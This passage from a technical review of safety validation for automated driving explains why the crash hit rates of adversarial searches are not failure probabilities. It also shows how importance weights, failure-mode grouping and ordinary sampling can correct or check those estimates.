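Reference drivers that can only brake similarly fail to identify crashes that steering would have avoided. On data from a German roundabout, the share of collisions that Xiao and colleagues could attribute to the tested driver fell to 57.5%, but some of the remaining crashes may have been avoidable by steering. Under RSS, as Corso and colleagues applied it, a car is also not at fault for hitting a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment, even if a cautious human would have slowed down on seeing someone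 at the kerb.

Defenders of filters can reply that an unfiltered search also applies a standard, because it treats every collision as equally informative. At the crosswalk, this produced 25 failures that no one could fix. A written rule at least lets others see the standard and change it. Using several reference drivers also shows where the judgement is uncertain. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions and none avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver is used.

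This reply is convincing when the filter is applied after the search, because the excused crashes stay on record and engineers can review them under another rule. It is weaker when the filter is part of the reward, because the agent then learns to avoid the excused crashes, and later analysis can't recover the ones it never tried. Putting the filter in the reward saves a lot of simulation, but the tester should also run a search without it and inspect the crashes that the filter would have removed.

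### Finding out which failures are missing

The hit rate alone does not show whether the failures found are skewed toward one kind. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports the same hit rate, 51.43%, for a rule-based driver and the Intelligent Driver Model. The rule-based driver's crashes were mostly side impacts, while the Intelligent Driver Model's were spread evenly over the front, sides and rear.

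The tester therefore has to group the failures. *Dynasto* turns each one into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision. It measures the difference between two sequences by how many events must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. It then links each failure to the most similar ones and looks for tightly connected groups. This reduced about 200 failures per driver to about 12 failure modes, including failing to brake for a slowing vehicle and changing lanes into a neighbouring vehicle.

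The number of failure modes depends heavily on the grouping rule. Ghazal and colleagues group scenarios by the other vehicles' positions and speeds over time and report an average of 404 groups per run. Counts from two searches are comparable only if the same rule groups the failures from both, so this average doesn't mean that their search found over 30 times as many kinds of failure as *Dynasto*.

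Ruan and colleagues measure coverage without grouping crashes. They divide the possible combinations of risk and feasibility into 1,600 cells and count how many the crashing runs visit while escape is still possible. In the red-light scenario, their full method covered 20.9% of the cells, compared with 9.6% with only the risk signal and 8.4% with only the feasibility score. But two very different crashes can fall into the same cell, and the measure uses the same signals that the method was built to control.

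A list of failure types drawn up before the search makes it easy to see which types the search missed. Automatic grouping can't show this because it only sorts the failures that were found. Chen and colleagues use five types of conflict from earlier research: merging paths, crossing paths, an obstructed path, and head-on meetings with or without room to pass. On the straight road, their method found up to 12 types of collision with Apollo, and a competing method, MOSAT, found 10. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) sorts the crashes of two learned drivers into collisions with roadside objects, with pedestrians, and with the front, side or rear of other vehicles. Side collisions were the most common.

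The tester should also repeat the search with a different signal. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) did this for a highway driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. One search used the distance to the vehicle ahead. Another used the gap between the policy's estimated value for its best action and its average estimate across all actions, assuming that a large gap marks a critical moment. A third combined distance with a neural network trained on situations that people had labelled as dangerous.

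The gap in action values made little difference to the share of time steps that broke the RSS rules. The gap can be large when the car is safely boxed in by traffic, because only one action is sensible, and small just before an unavoidable crash, because every action is equally bad. The human labels had a clearer effect, raising the median share of improper steps from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations. In the single runs that Du and Driggs-Campbell describe, the distance search produced unsafe following and a lane change too close to the vehicle ahead, while the search based on action values produced lane changes that forced other vehicles to brake.

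The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds ten modes, another finds eight, and five appear in both, so that together they have found 13. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures would give a total of 10 × 8/5 = 16 modes, which leaves three undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because different searches tend to find the same easy modes. If a mode remains undiscovered, a failure probability estimated from the searches can also be too low.

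It also helps to plot the number of failure modes found against the number of runs. If the curve is still rising, the search should continue. A flat curve may mean that few modes are left to find, or that the agent has settled on one kind of crash. Restarting with a new reward signal and new starting conditions can help tell the two apart. If new modes appear, the first search stopped too early.

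## Why the search's failure count is not a failure rate

When 980 of a search's 1,000 runs end in a crash, many papers report a 98% failure rate. That number mostly measures how well the search agent has learned to cause crashes. The same driving policy might crash in 2% of ordinary runs, or far fewer.

### Two averages over the same failures

Let x stand for all the disturbances in one run, and let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in the failure set and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability and the expected search hit rate are then

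failure probability = Σ p(x) f(x)

search hit rate = Σ q(x) f(x),

where p(x) is the probability of those disturbances under the disturbance model, q(x) is their probability under the proposal distribution, and each sum covers every possible run. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, define the two quantities separately and note that people sometimes call the hit rate the failure rate.

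Suppose a car fails if and only if a pedestrian stumbles, which happens in one ordinary run in 1,000. If the search agent makes the pedestrian stumble in 900 runs out of 1,000, the search's hit rate is 90%, but the car's failure probability in ordinary driving is still 0.1%.

The proposal distribution depends on the reward, the solver (the algorithm that maximizes the reward) and the budget. Suppose an agent needs 500 runs to learn to cause a crash and then succeeds 90% of the time. Its hit rate is close to zero after 500 runs, 45% after 1,000 and about 86% after 10,000. A perfect search would repeat one crash in every run, so its hit rate would approach 100% for any driver that can fail, however rarely it does.

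Moss and colleagues (2023) used a mathematical test problem with two separate failure regions to show how much the search rule matters. They tested 90 points in each search, then estimated the failure probability from a statistical model fitted to the results.

| What the search looked for | Hit rate | Relative error of the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the model was uncertain | 4.4% | 4.4% |
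| Edges of the failure regions | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Likely failures | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The search with the highest hit rate gave a much worse estimate than the search with the lowest. The same study tested a neural network that detects runways for landing aircraft. The network failed in 571 of the 999 cases generated by the search, or 57.2%, but its estimated failure probability was only 0.58%. Ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 cases.

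### One driver under three searches

The 2021 risk assessment by Moss and colleagues contains the same contrast for driving. In the highway stopping scenario, the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model failed in 2.16% of runs under random sampling and 8.60% under Monte Carlo tree search.

Tree search normally judges a disturbance by choosing the rest of the run's disturbances at random and observing the outcome. Moss and colleagues instead chose those later disturbances with a neural network they had already trained to cause failures. The hit rate rose to between 98.2% and 100%, depending on what information the network received.

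The table gives the hit rates for all six scenarios, averaged over five random seeds with 1,000 runs each. Both tree searches used the closing-distance term.

| Scenario | Random sampling | Tree search | Tree search with the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 18.86% | 69.73% | 99.86% |
| Left turn | 10.6% | 74.9% | 99.66% |
| Head-on turn | 3.18% | 17.08% | 27.41% |
| Highway stopping | 2.16% | 8.60% | 100% |
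| Crossing intersection | 0.54% | 34.09% | 99.30% |
| Highway merging | 0.16% | 10.05% | 99.96% |

The random-sampling column gives estimates of the failure probability under the assumed sensor noise, but the estimate for highway merging is rough because it is based on about eight failures.

No fixed factor converts a hit rate into a failure probability. The trained network multiplied the share of failing runs by about 5 at the crosswalk and by more than 600 in highway merging. It also changed how the scenarios rank by that share. Under random sampling, the driver failed about 20 times as often in the head-on turn as in highway merging, yet the head-on turn has by far the lowest hit rate in the last column. That hit rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across seeds, so the search probably found few failures with some seeds.

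### A biased probability inside a risk score

Moss and colleagues call the hit rate a "biased probability of failure", but they still include it in a score that compares the risk of three drivers, none of which is a learned policy. The three are the Intelligent Driver Model, the Princeton driver model and a predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead at every step.

The score combines seven measures. Four describe the closing speed at collision, a proxy for severity. The other three are the hit rate, how early the first failure occurred, and the likelihood of the most likely failure. Moss and colleagues plot the seven values around a circle and use the enclosed area as the measure of risk.

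| Driver | Hit rate over all scenarios | Risk with failure measures weighted by 10 | Risk with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 87.7% | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton model | 71.6% | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Predictive controller | 33.1% | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The predictive controller is the least risky driver under one set of weights and the riskiest under the other. It had the lowest hit rate, but its collisions were on average more than twice as fast as those of the Intelligent Driver Model. Moss and colleagues take this as a reason to let developers or policy makers choose the weights.

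Choosing better weights would not remove the bias. Moss and colleagues give random-sampling results only for the Intelligent Driver Model, so the predictive controller's low hit rate could mean that it drives more safely or that the search was worse at finding its failures. The severity measures have a similar problem because they average over the collisions the search produced. If the search finds mostly gentle bumps with one driver and mostly fast impacts with another, their severity scores will differ even if their ordinary crashes are equally severe.

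The area is also an awkward way to combine the measures. If straight lines join the seven points, the area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring values. The hit rate and the earliness of the first failure are neighbours, so weighting each by 10 multiplies their product by 100. The score also depends on the order of the axes.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose policy A fails to detect pedestrians who walk out from behind a parked van, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary runs. Suppose policy B has 100 unrelated faults. A different coincidence triggers each fault, such as glare at the moment a cyclist swerves, and each coincidence also occurs once in 10,000 ordinary runs.

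A distance signal helps the search agent find policy A's fault quickly. Suppose the agent takes 100 runs to learn how to cause the failure, then causes it in 95% of later runs. Against policy B, the signal barely changes until all the conditions for a failure coincide, so suppose the search only doubles that policy's ordinary failure rate.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01% | 1% |
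| Failures in a million ordinary runs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Failures in 1,000 searched runs | 855 | 20 |
| Search hit rate | 85.5% | 2% |

Policy A looks about 43 times worse than policy B by hit rate, although policy B fails 100 times as often in ordinary driving. With a much larger budget, the agent might also learn to cause one of policy B's failures reliably. Both hit rates would then approach 95%, and the tester could not use them to tell the policies apart. Importance weights can in principle correct the comparison, because the average weight of a failing run would be about 0.0001 for policy A and 0.5 for policy B.

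### Time to first failure and the likeliest failure

If runs are sampled at random, the number of runs to the first failure can be used to estimate the failure probability p, since its average is 1/p, but the estimate is noisy. The standard deviation of a single count is about equal to its mean, so even the mean of five counts has a standard error of about 45%. In the random runs of Moss and colleagues, the first failure came on average at run 84 at the crossing intersection and run 71 in the head-on turn, although the driver failed about six times as often in the head-on turn.

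In a guided search, the time to first failure mainly measures the search rather than the driver. In searches using the trained network, the Intelligent Driver Model failed in the first run in five of the six scenarios with every seed. At the crosswalk, all three drivers failed in the first run, so the measure could not distinguish them. The measure also excludes the runs used to train the network.

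The likelihood of the most likely failure found is better than the failure count for comparing policies, because it comes from the disturbance model and repeating a crash does not raise it. A longer search can only find a more likely failure or leave the result unchanged. But this measure ignores how many failures there are. If each fault in the example corresponds to a single sequence of disturbances, policies A and B tie, since every one of their failures has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If policy B instead had 200 faults at 1 in 20,000 each, it would look twice as safe as policy A but fail 100 times as often.

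The measure also depends on the solver. In highway stopping, the trained networks alone found crashes with best log-likelihoods from −791 to −155. Tree search guided by the same networks reached values around zero, and random sampling reached 1.20. A tester who used only the networks would have concluded that every crash required very improbable sensor errors.

The likelihoods here are probability densities, so they also change with the units of measurement. The risk score uses the density itself instead of its logarithm, so likelihood has almost no effect on the score in most scenarios. This may explain why the Intelligent Driver Model scored 72.7 in highway stopping, where the densities are unusually high, and no more than 27.6 in any other scenario.

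### What a hit rate can support

Any hit rate above zero shows that a driver can fail. Researchers can also use hit rates to compare the efficiency of two searches if both use the same driver, scenarios, failure set and amount of simulation. Even then, one search can have a higher hit rate just because it finds the same crash repeatedly.

Regression testing, which checks whether a software update has made anything worse, is another sound use if the search stays frozen. Suppose a tester saves 1,000 sequences of disturbances, of which 800 make the old version fail and 50 make the new version fail. The new version is better on those sequences but not necessarily 16 times safer, because the search targeted the old version's faults and the sequences may miss any new ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained scene generator similarly finds mainly the failures of the policy it trained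 against and does not transfer to others. The tester should therefore also run a fresh search against the new version and report its result separately.

A saved sequence gives both versions identical disturbances, whereas a frozen search agent reacts to the car and may disturb each version differently. Moss and colleagues also mention differential adaptive stress testing, which searches for disturbances that make one system fail but not the other. This can find faults that the saved sequences miss.

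A frozen search that favours neither policy can rank two policies in the kind of traffic it produces. Extending the ranking to ordinary traffic usually requires importance weights or a separate random test. Neither is needed if every sequence that makes policy C fail also makes policy D fail, because C's failure probability then cannot be higher than D's under any disturbance model. A single saved sequence that makes C fail but not D would disprove this condition, but no finite set of saved sequences can prove it.

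### Collision rates in recent papers

Papers on adversarial scenarios often grade a scenario generator by its collision rate. In *DeepMF*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat a higher rate as a sign of more challenging scenarios. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 34% of the scenarios from the weakest generator they tested and in 88% of those from their own. They don't report how often the same driver crashes without an attack, so readers cannot tell how many crashes the generators added.

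They also report a 93% collision rate for a car that simply replays its recorded path. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly require a good test scenario to carry a high risk of collision when the tested car does not react. A car that cannot react has no driving policy to test, so its collision rate describes only the generator. *KG-ASG* (2026) warns that pile-ups and unclear responsibility can inflate the reported success of an attack.

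*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does include a baseline without an adversary. It compares how the Intelligent Driver Model and a policy trained by reinforcement learning perform against a new generator called ADV-0 and seven other attack methods. The table shows five of these eight methods.

| Other traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Learned policy |
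|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no attack | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| GOOSE | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| SEAL | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| ADV-0 | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 74.7% | 69.6% |

The learned policy's collision rate ranges from 13.9% to 69.6% depending on the attack, and under GOOSE it is lower than with no attack. The learned policy crashes less often than the Intelligent Driver Model in most conditions but slightly more often under AdvTrajOpt and SEAL, though those two differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

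The baseline helps judge how much an attack adds, but 16.8% is not a failure rate in ordinary driving. Recorded vehicles cannot react, so one may hit the tested car from behind just because the tested car drives more slowly than the car it replaces in the recording.

Wu and colleagues also report collision rates with and without a search, using traffic that reacts. Averaged over 12 combinations of drivers and traffic, 1.34% of runs from recorded starting scenes ended in a collision, compared with 4.20% of runs from scenes produced by the search. The tested car was at fault in 0.15% of runs from recorded scenes and 0.97% of runs from the search's scenes. Even without a search, the collision rate depended heavily on the traffic. A car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 0.3% of runs when the other vehicles used the same model and in 3.8% when they followed an aggressive learned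 policy.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) evaluates learned policies on 200 randomly chosen recorded scenes and, separately, on a set selected for high risk. Keeping the results separate helps readers see whether training on dangerous scenarios has harmed normal driving. But 200 scenes are too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. A policy that didn't crash in any of them could still have a crash rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

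## Correcting a guided search with importance weights

Importance weights correct the failure count of a guided search run by run. In the example of the stumbling pedestrian, stumbling is 900 times as common in the search as in ordinary driving, so each stumbling run counts as 1/900 of a failure. The 900 failures add up to one failure in 1,000 runs, which gives the correct failure probability of 0.1%.

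### The estimator and its variance

With p(x) again for the disturbance model, q(x) for the proposal distribution and f(x) for failure (1) or no failure (0), the tester draws N runs from q(x) and computes

estimate = (1/N) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(x_N)f(x_N)], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The average contribution of a single run is

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = P,

where P is the failure probability. Since q(x) cancels, the estimate is right on average whatever reward the search agent maximized. Shaping affects only how much the estimate varies:

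variance = (1/N) × [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − P²].

Because q(x) is in the denominator, the failures that the search rarely causes contribute most of the variance. If a failure occurs 1,000 times less often than it should, its term is 1,000 times too large.

The survey by Corso and colleagues describes the ideal proposal distribution, which draws only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every weight then equals the failure probability P, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing P, but testers can try to approximate it. Adaptive stress testing does not do this, because it aims at a single failure.

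A proposal can also produce many failures that each add almost nothing to a weighted estimate. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes a left turn in which the tested car predicts whether it can cross before another car arrives. Drawing every disturbance with equal probability caused more failures than ordinary sampling, but those failures were extremely unlikely, so their weights would be tiny.

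Long runs make the problem worse. Suppose a sensor error has no effect on the crash, but the search agent still shifts it by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 100 steps. This multiplies the first term of the variance by e⁹, or about 8,100. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would multiply it by only about 2.7.

### Conditions on the proposal

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the disturbance model allows, so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is. Otherwise, the weighted average omits the failures that the proposal can't produce and comes out too low. A trained search agent often breaks this rule by always choosing the same disturbance in a given state. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) fixes this by centring the ordinary bell curve on the agent's choice, so that every disturbance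 remains possible while the runs still lean toward failure.

The tester must also know both probabilities. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that this doesn't require access to the inside of the driving policy. The starting scene, the sensors and the car's reactions contribute the same factors to p(x) and q(x), so these cancel and leave

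w = [p(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] × … × [p(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)],

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state in which the agent chose it. The tester only has to record two probabilities per step. Some search methods can't supply the second one. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, chooses disturbances by a rule that depends on everything already in the tree, and it often takes the best-scoring branch outright.

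Finally, the proposal must not depend on the outcomes of the runs that will be weighted with it. The simplest way to ensure this is to finish the search, freeze the agent and then draw new runs. The tester can also keep improving the proposal in rounds, as long as each run keeps the weight from the version that produced it and the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Each new run then still contributes P on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

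### Why training logs usually don't qualify

Search agents produce thousands of failures while they learn, but these runs are hard to weight correctly, so they can't easily replace new ones. The logs usually contain the disturbances but not the probability with which the agent chose them at the time. Recomputing the probabilities from the finished agent gives the wrong weights, because an earlier version made the choices. Some algorithms also update the agent in the middle of a run, and go-explore restarts many runs from the same stored point, so those runs are not independent draws from any one proposal distribution.

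Keeping only the 25 highest-scoring failures also biases the estimate, because the log then omits runs that belong in the denominator. Stopping at the first failure biases it too, even with ordinary sampling. If P is 1% and the tester reports one divided by the number of runs, the average report is about 4.7%, because early failures give very high estimates that the low estimates from long waits don't offset.

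### An estimate that misses most of the risk

A valid proposal can still give a badly wrong estimate of the failure probability. Suppose a driving policy has two failure modes. Mode A occurs in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary runs and mode B in 4 of every 10,000, so the failure probability is 5 in 10,000. A search agent guided by a distance signal causes mode A in 90% of its runs and mode B in 1 of every 10 million. For simplicity, suppose that all runs in the same mode have the same weight.

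Each run in mode A has a weight of 0.0001/0.9, or 1/9,000. In 10,000 runs, the tester sees about 9,000 in mode A and almost certainly none in mode B. The estimate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.99 to 1.01 in 10,000, but the true value is 5 in 10,000.

The estimator is still unbiased. About one campaign in 1,000 will include a run in mode B, whose weight of 4,000 raises the estimate to 40%. The average estimate over all campaigns is exactly 5 in 10,000, but a tester runs only one campaign, which will almost certainly miss mode B and underestimate the failure rate.

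A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the disturbance model. If that share is 10%, the proposal becomes 0.1p(x) + 0.9q(x), so no weight can exceed 10. Mode B then occurs in about 4 runs in 100,000, and a campaign of 10,000 runs has about a one-in-three chance of including it.

| Runs in mode B | Chance | Estimate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1 |
| One | 27% | 11 |
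| Two | 5% | 21 |
| Three or more | 1% | 31 or more |

The average is still 5, but no single campaign produces a result close to it. The tester would need about 75,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing mode B. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 1.6 million runs, compared with 200,000 for ordinary sampling alone. The safeguard limits the damage from a poor search without improving the search itself. A 10% share can never require more than about ten times as many runs as ordinary sampling.

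The cap of 10 also depends on choosing between the two distributions only once per run. Lipkis and Agogino choose again at every step, with a 5% chance of ordinary sampling. Each step can multiply the weight by up to 20, so the cap over ten steps is about ten trillion.

Even so, Lipkis and Agogino got a reasonable estimate on a very simple problem. A simulated aircraft drifts in gusty wind without correcting its course, so there is no control policy to test, and it fails if it lands too far to the left or right. They calculated the true failure probability exactly, as 4.0 in 10 trillion. They then trained a search agent with a reward for getting closer to failure and drew 10 million weighted runs, which gave an estimate of 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. Ordinary sampling would have needed more than a trillion runs to expect a single failure. They warn that estimates from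 partly trained agents were consistently too low.

Delecki and colleagues report a case that closely resembles the missed mode. They used a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right and has a hand-written controller. One method they tested, a version of the cross-entropy method, learned to push in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were on average 54% too low. They varied by only about 5 percentage points, so repeating the whole procedure gave nearly the same wrong answer each time.

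### Effective sample size

Testers often check their weights by computing the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information. Ten failures of equal weight have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is only 1.2, because a single run determines almost the whole estimate.

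A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one is weak reassurance because the formula uses only the runs that the search produced. In the example with two modes, the 9,000 failures in mode A all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 9,000, the highest possible, even though the search missed the more important mode B. A single run in mode B would have reduced it to about 1.

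Another check is whether the weights of all runs, including safe ones, average about 1. This can expose a mistake in the recorded probabilities, but it can't detect mode B, because the missing mode would change the average by only 0.0004. If the safe runs have similar weights, the standard error of the average is about 0.03.

Ordinary runs are more useful here, since 10,000 of them would give the tester a 98% chance of seeing mode B. Lipkis and Agogino recommend ordinary sampling as an independent upper bound on the failure probability even when it finds no failures, since 10,000 runs without a failure put that probability below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Ordinary sampling becomes less helpful as policies improve. For failures that occur once in a billion runs, the tester has to find other modes through different starting conditions, different near-failure signals or diversity bonuses,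 and then include those modes in the frozen proposal.

### Learning from the failures of weaker drivers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) estimated the failure probability of two learned policies. One drove a car around simulated tracks without other traffic and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The search controlled only the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the initial posture for the humanoid.

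Uesato and colleagues' near-failure signal was a neural network that predicted the probability of failure from those conditions. The finished humanoid policy typically failed once in 110,000 runs, far too rarely to train such a network, so they trained it on failures that earlier, weaker versions of the policy had produced during training. This works if the finished policy fails in similar situations, even if much less often.

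The best proposal draws each starting condition in proportion to p(x)√F(x), where F(x) is the true probability of failure from x. The square root appears because chance still affects the run after it starts. A track that causes a crash 1% of the time should get a tenth of the emphasis of one that always causes a crash, rather than a hundredth. The tester approximates this proposal by generating ordinary tracks and accepting each with a probability equal to the square root of the network's prediction. Rejected tracks take almost no computation because the tester never simulates them.

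| Task | Runs with random testing | Runs with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, estimate the failure probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, estimate the failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a driving failure about 200 times more efficient, but it made estimating the probability of failure only about 15 times more efficient. For the humanoid, the gains were about 3,100 and 34 times. The gains are smaller for estimation because the search must visit all the important modes, whereas finding a failure requires only one good guess. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. An estimate counted as good if the method came within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

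Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal must have covered the failures well, since the estimates would have varied widely if it had neglected some. The argument is sound here because they repeated the estimates many times and compared them with millions of ordinary runs. A tester who can run only one campaign can't make either check. The estimator is unbiased as long as the network never predicts a probability of exactly zero, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates will often be too low if the network greatly underestimates the probability of some failures. They suggest running ordinary sampling alongside it and using the ordinary estimate if that sampling finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

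The method also helped rank policies. After 500,000 runs, ordinary sampling had found no failure in 36 of 50 humanoid policies, so it couldn't rank those 36 against each other. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave a policy more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary sampling would be expected to pick.

### Searching by time to collision

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested two learned highway drivers, one that relied mainly on laser scans and one that also used camera images. The search controlled the starting positions, angles and speeds of five other vehicles on the road, and 404 numbers in the neural network that drove them. The disturbance model for those numbers came from recorded highway traffic.

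The near-failure signal was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as a failure if this fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. The cross-entropy method then worked in rounds:

1. It drew several thousand runs from the current proposal.
2. It kept the 1% with the shortest times to collision.
3. It weighted those runs by p(x)/q(x) and moved the proposal toward them.

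After the last round, O'Kelly and colleagues froze the most dangerous proposal and drew fresh runs for the estimate, as the conditions require. The table gives failures per million runs, with standard errors, for the driver with laser scans.

| Threshold | 1.3 million ordinary runs | 100,000 guided runs | 100,000 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20.0 ± 14.1 |
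| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15.0 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The guided runs gave a smaller error than ordinary sampling at the rarest thresholds but had no advantage at 0.20 seconds. This comparison leaves out the search itself, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. With the same total of 600,000 runs, ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the 0.14-second threshold, roughly half that of the guided estimate.

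The search needed fewer runs for the camera-based driver: 20,000, followed by 50,000 for the estimate. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, the guided estimate was 59 ± 18 failures per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 ordinary runs. The guided estimate was lower at all four thresholds, and at 0.24 seconds the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, especially since the thresholds share many of the same runs, but a partly missed failure mode would produce the same pattern. There was no larger set of ordinary runs to settle the question.

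The guided error bars may also be too narrow. The disturbance model for starting positions is a Beta(2, 2) curve, which falls to zero at both ends of the range. The search could use any Beta curve with parameters between 1.5 and 7. A parameter of 4 or more makes the proposal fall so quickly toward one end that the variance of the weighted estimate is infinite if failures can occur there. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the search halved the variance of the starting conditions, and a symmetric Beta curve with half the original variance has both parameters at 4.5, above the threshold of 4.

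The choice of signal affects the result in a way that weights can't correct. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car, so sideswipes gave smaller values than front or rear collisions and made up many of the most dangerous events. Since the same signal defined the failure set, the estimate is the probability of a low score on that measure, not of a crash.

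### Changing traffic only at critical moments

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning for testing automated vehicles. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system with a conventional planner, on physical tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. Their university's news service, Michigan Engineering (2023), reported that the trained virtual vehicles can make testing thousands of times faster.

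The method handles long runs by changing the probabilities of other vehicles' manoeuvres only at critical moments. The vehicles behave normally the rest of the time, and each unchanged moment contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight, so the weights vary much less. Training also skips the uneventful moments and connects the critical ones directly, which lets the reward for a crash reach the earlier decision that led to it.

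Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out the mathematics of this approach. The near-failure signal is Q(s, a), the probability of a crash after another vehicle makes manoeuvre a in state s. The ideal proposal multiplies each manoeuvre's ordinary probability by Q and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle ahead brakes hard with an ordinary probability of 1 in 1,000. If hard braking leads to a crash 10% of the time and any other manoeuvre leads to one once in 100,000 times, the vehicle brakes hard about 91% of the time under the ideal proposal.

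In practice the tester doesn't know Q for the car under test, so they calculate it from a surrogate, a simpler driver that stands in for the real one. If the surrogate never crashes after a certain manoeuvre, its Q is zero and the proposal never samples that manoeuvre, even though the car under test might crash. Yang, Bai and colleagues warn that this may make the estimated crash rate too low. They combine several surrogates, so that a manoeuvre stays in the test if any one of them could crash after it, and adjust the mix as results come in. The test can still miss a weakness that none of the surrogates shares.

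*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds a crash-rate test on the same principle, but changes the behaviour of only one other vehicle. Crashes that need two vehicles to do something unusual at once remain possible, but they may still be very rare in the test because the search makes only one of the two actions more common.

Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes the proposal as a weighted average of ordinary behaviour and the surrogate's dangerous behaviour, which reduces the effect of errors in the surrogate. As in the aircraft example, the mixing happens at individual moments, so with a 10% share of ordinary behaviour, a run with three altered moments can have a weight of up to 1,000.

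*TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, uses this kind of altered traffic to estimate crashes per mile without bias. The mileage needs weights as well as the crashes, because crashes end runs early and so reduce the distance driven. If the tester divides the weighted crashes by the raw mileage of the altered runs, the rate comes out too high.

### Weighting predictions instead of runs

Bayesian safety validation, the method behind the runway-detector example, uses a different kind of surrogate. Moss and colleagues fit a statistical model to the points already tested to predict the probability of failure everywhere else. The method uses these predictions as its near-failure signal, so it works even when the system reports only success or failure.

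The search chooses many of its test points by taking the single best one according to some score, so these points have no proposal probability and the tester can't weight them. Moss and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting the model's predictions instead. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two inputs, which for the runway detector are the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They then estimate the failure probability as the share of the grid's total ordinary probability that falls on predicted failures.

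This covers every part of the input space, but it is only as accurate as the model. On three test problems with known answers, the estimates after 999 tests were off by less than 1%. The edges-only search described earlier did much worse because, without exploration, it can concentrate on a single failure mode. The true answer for the runway detector is unknown, so the error can't be measured. Unlike a weighted average of real runs, the estimate for a deterministic system is not unbiased, because the model can completely miss a small failure region between the tested points.

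The grid also doesn't scale to long driving runs. A 100-step run at the crosswalk would need a 600-dimensional grid, which is impossible. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues draw the test points at random and weight the observed results, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This estimate is slightly biased for small samples but approaches the right answer as the sample grows, provided the proposal distribution covers safe runs as well as failures.

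### Proposals that respond to the state

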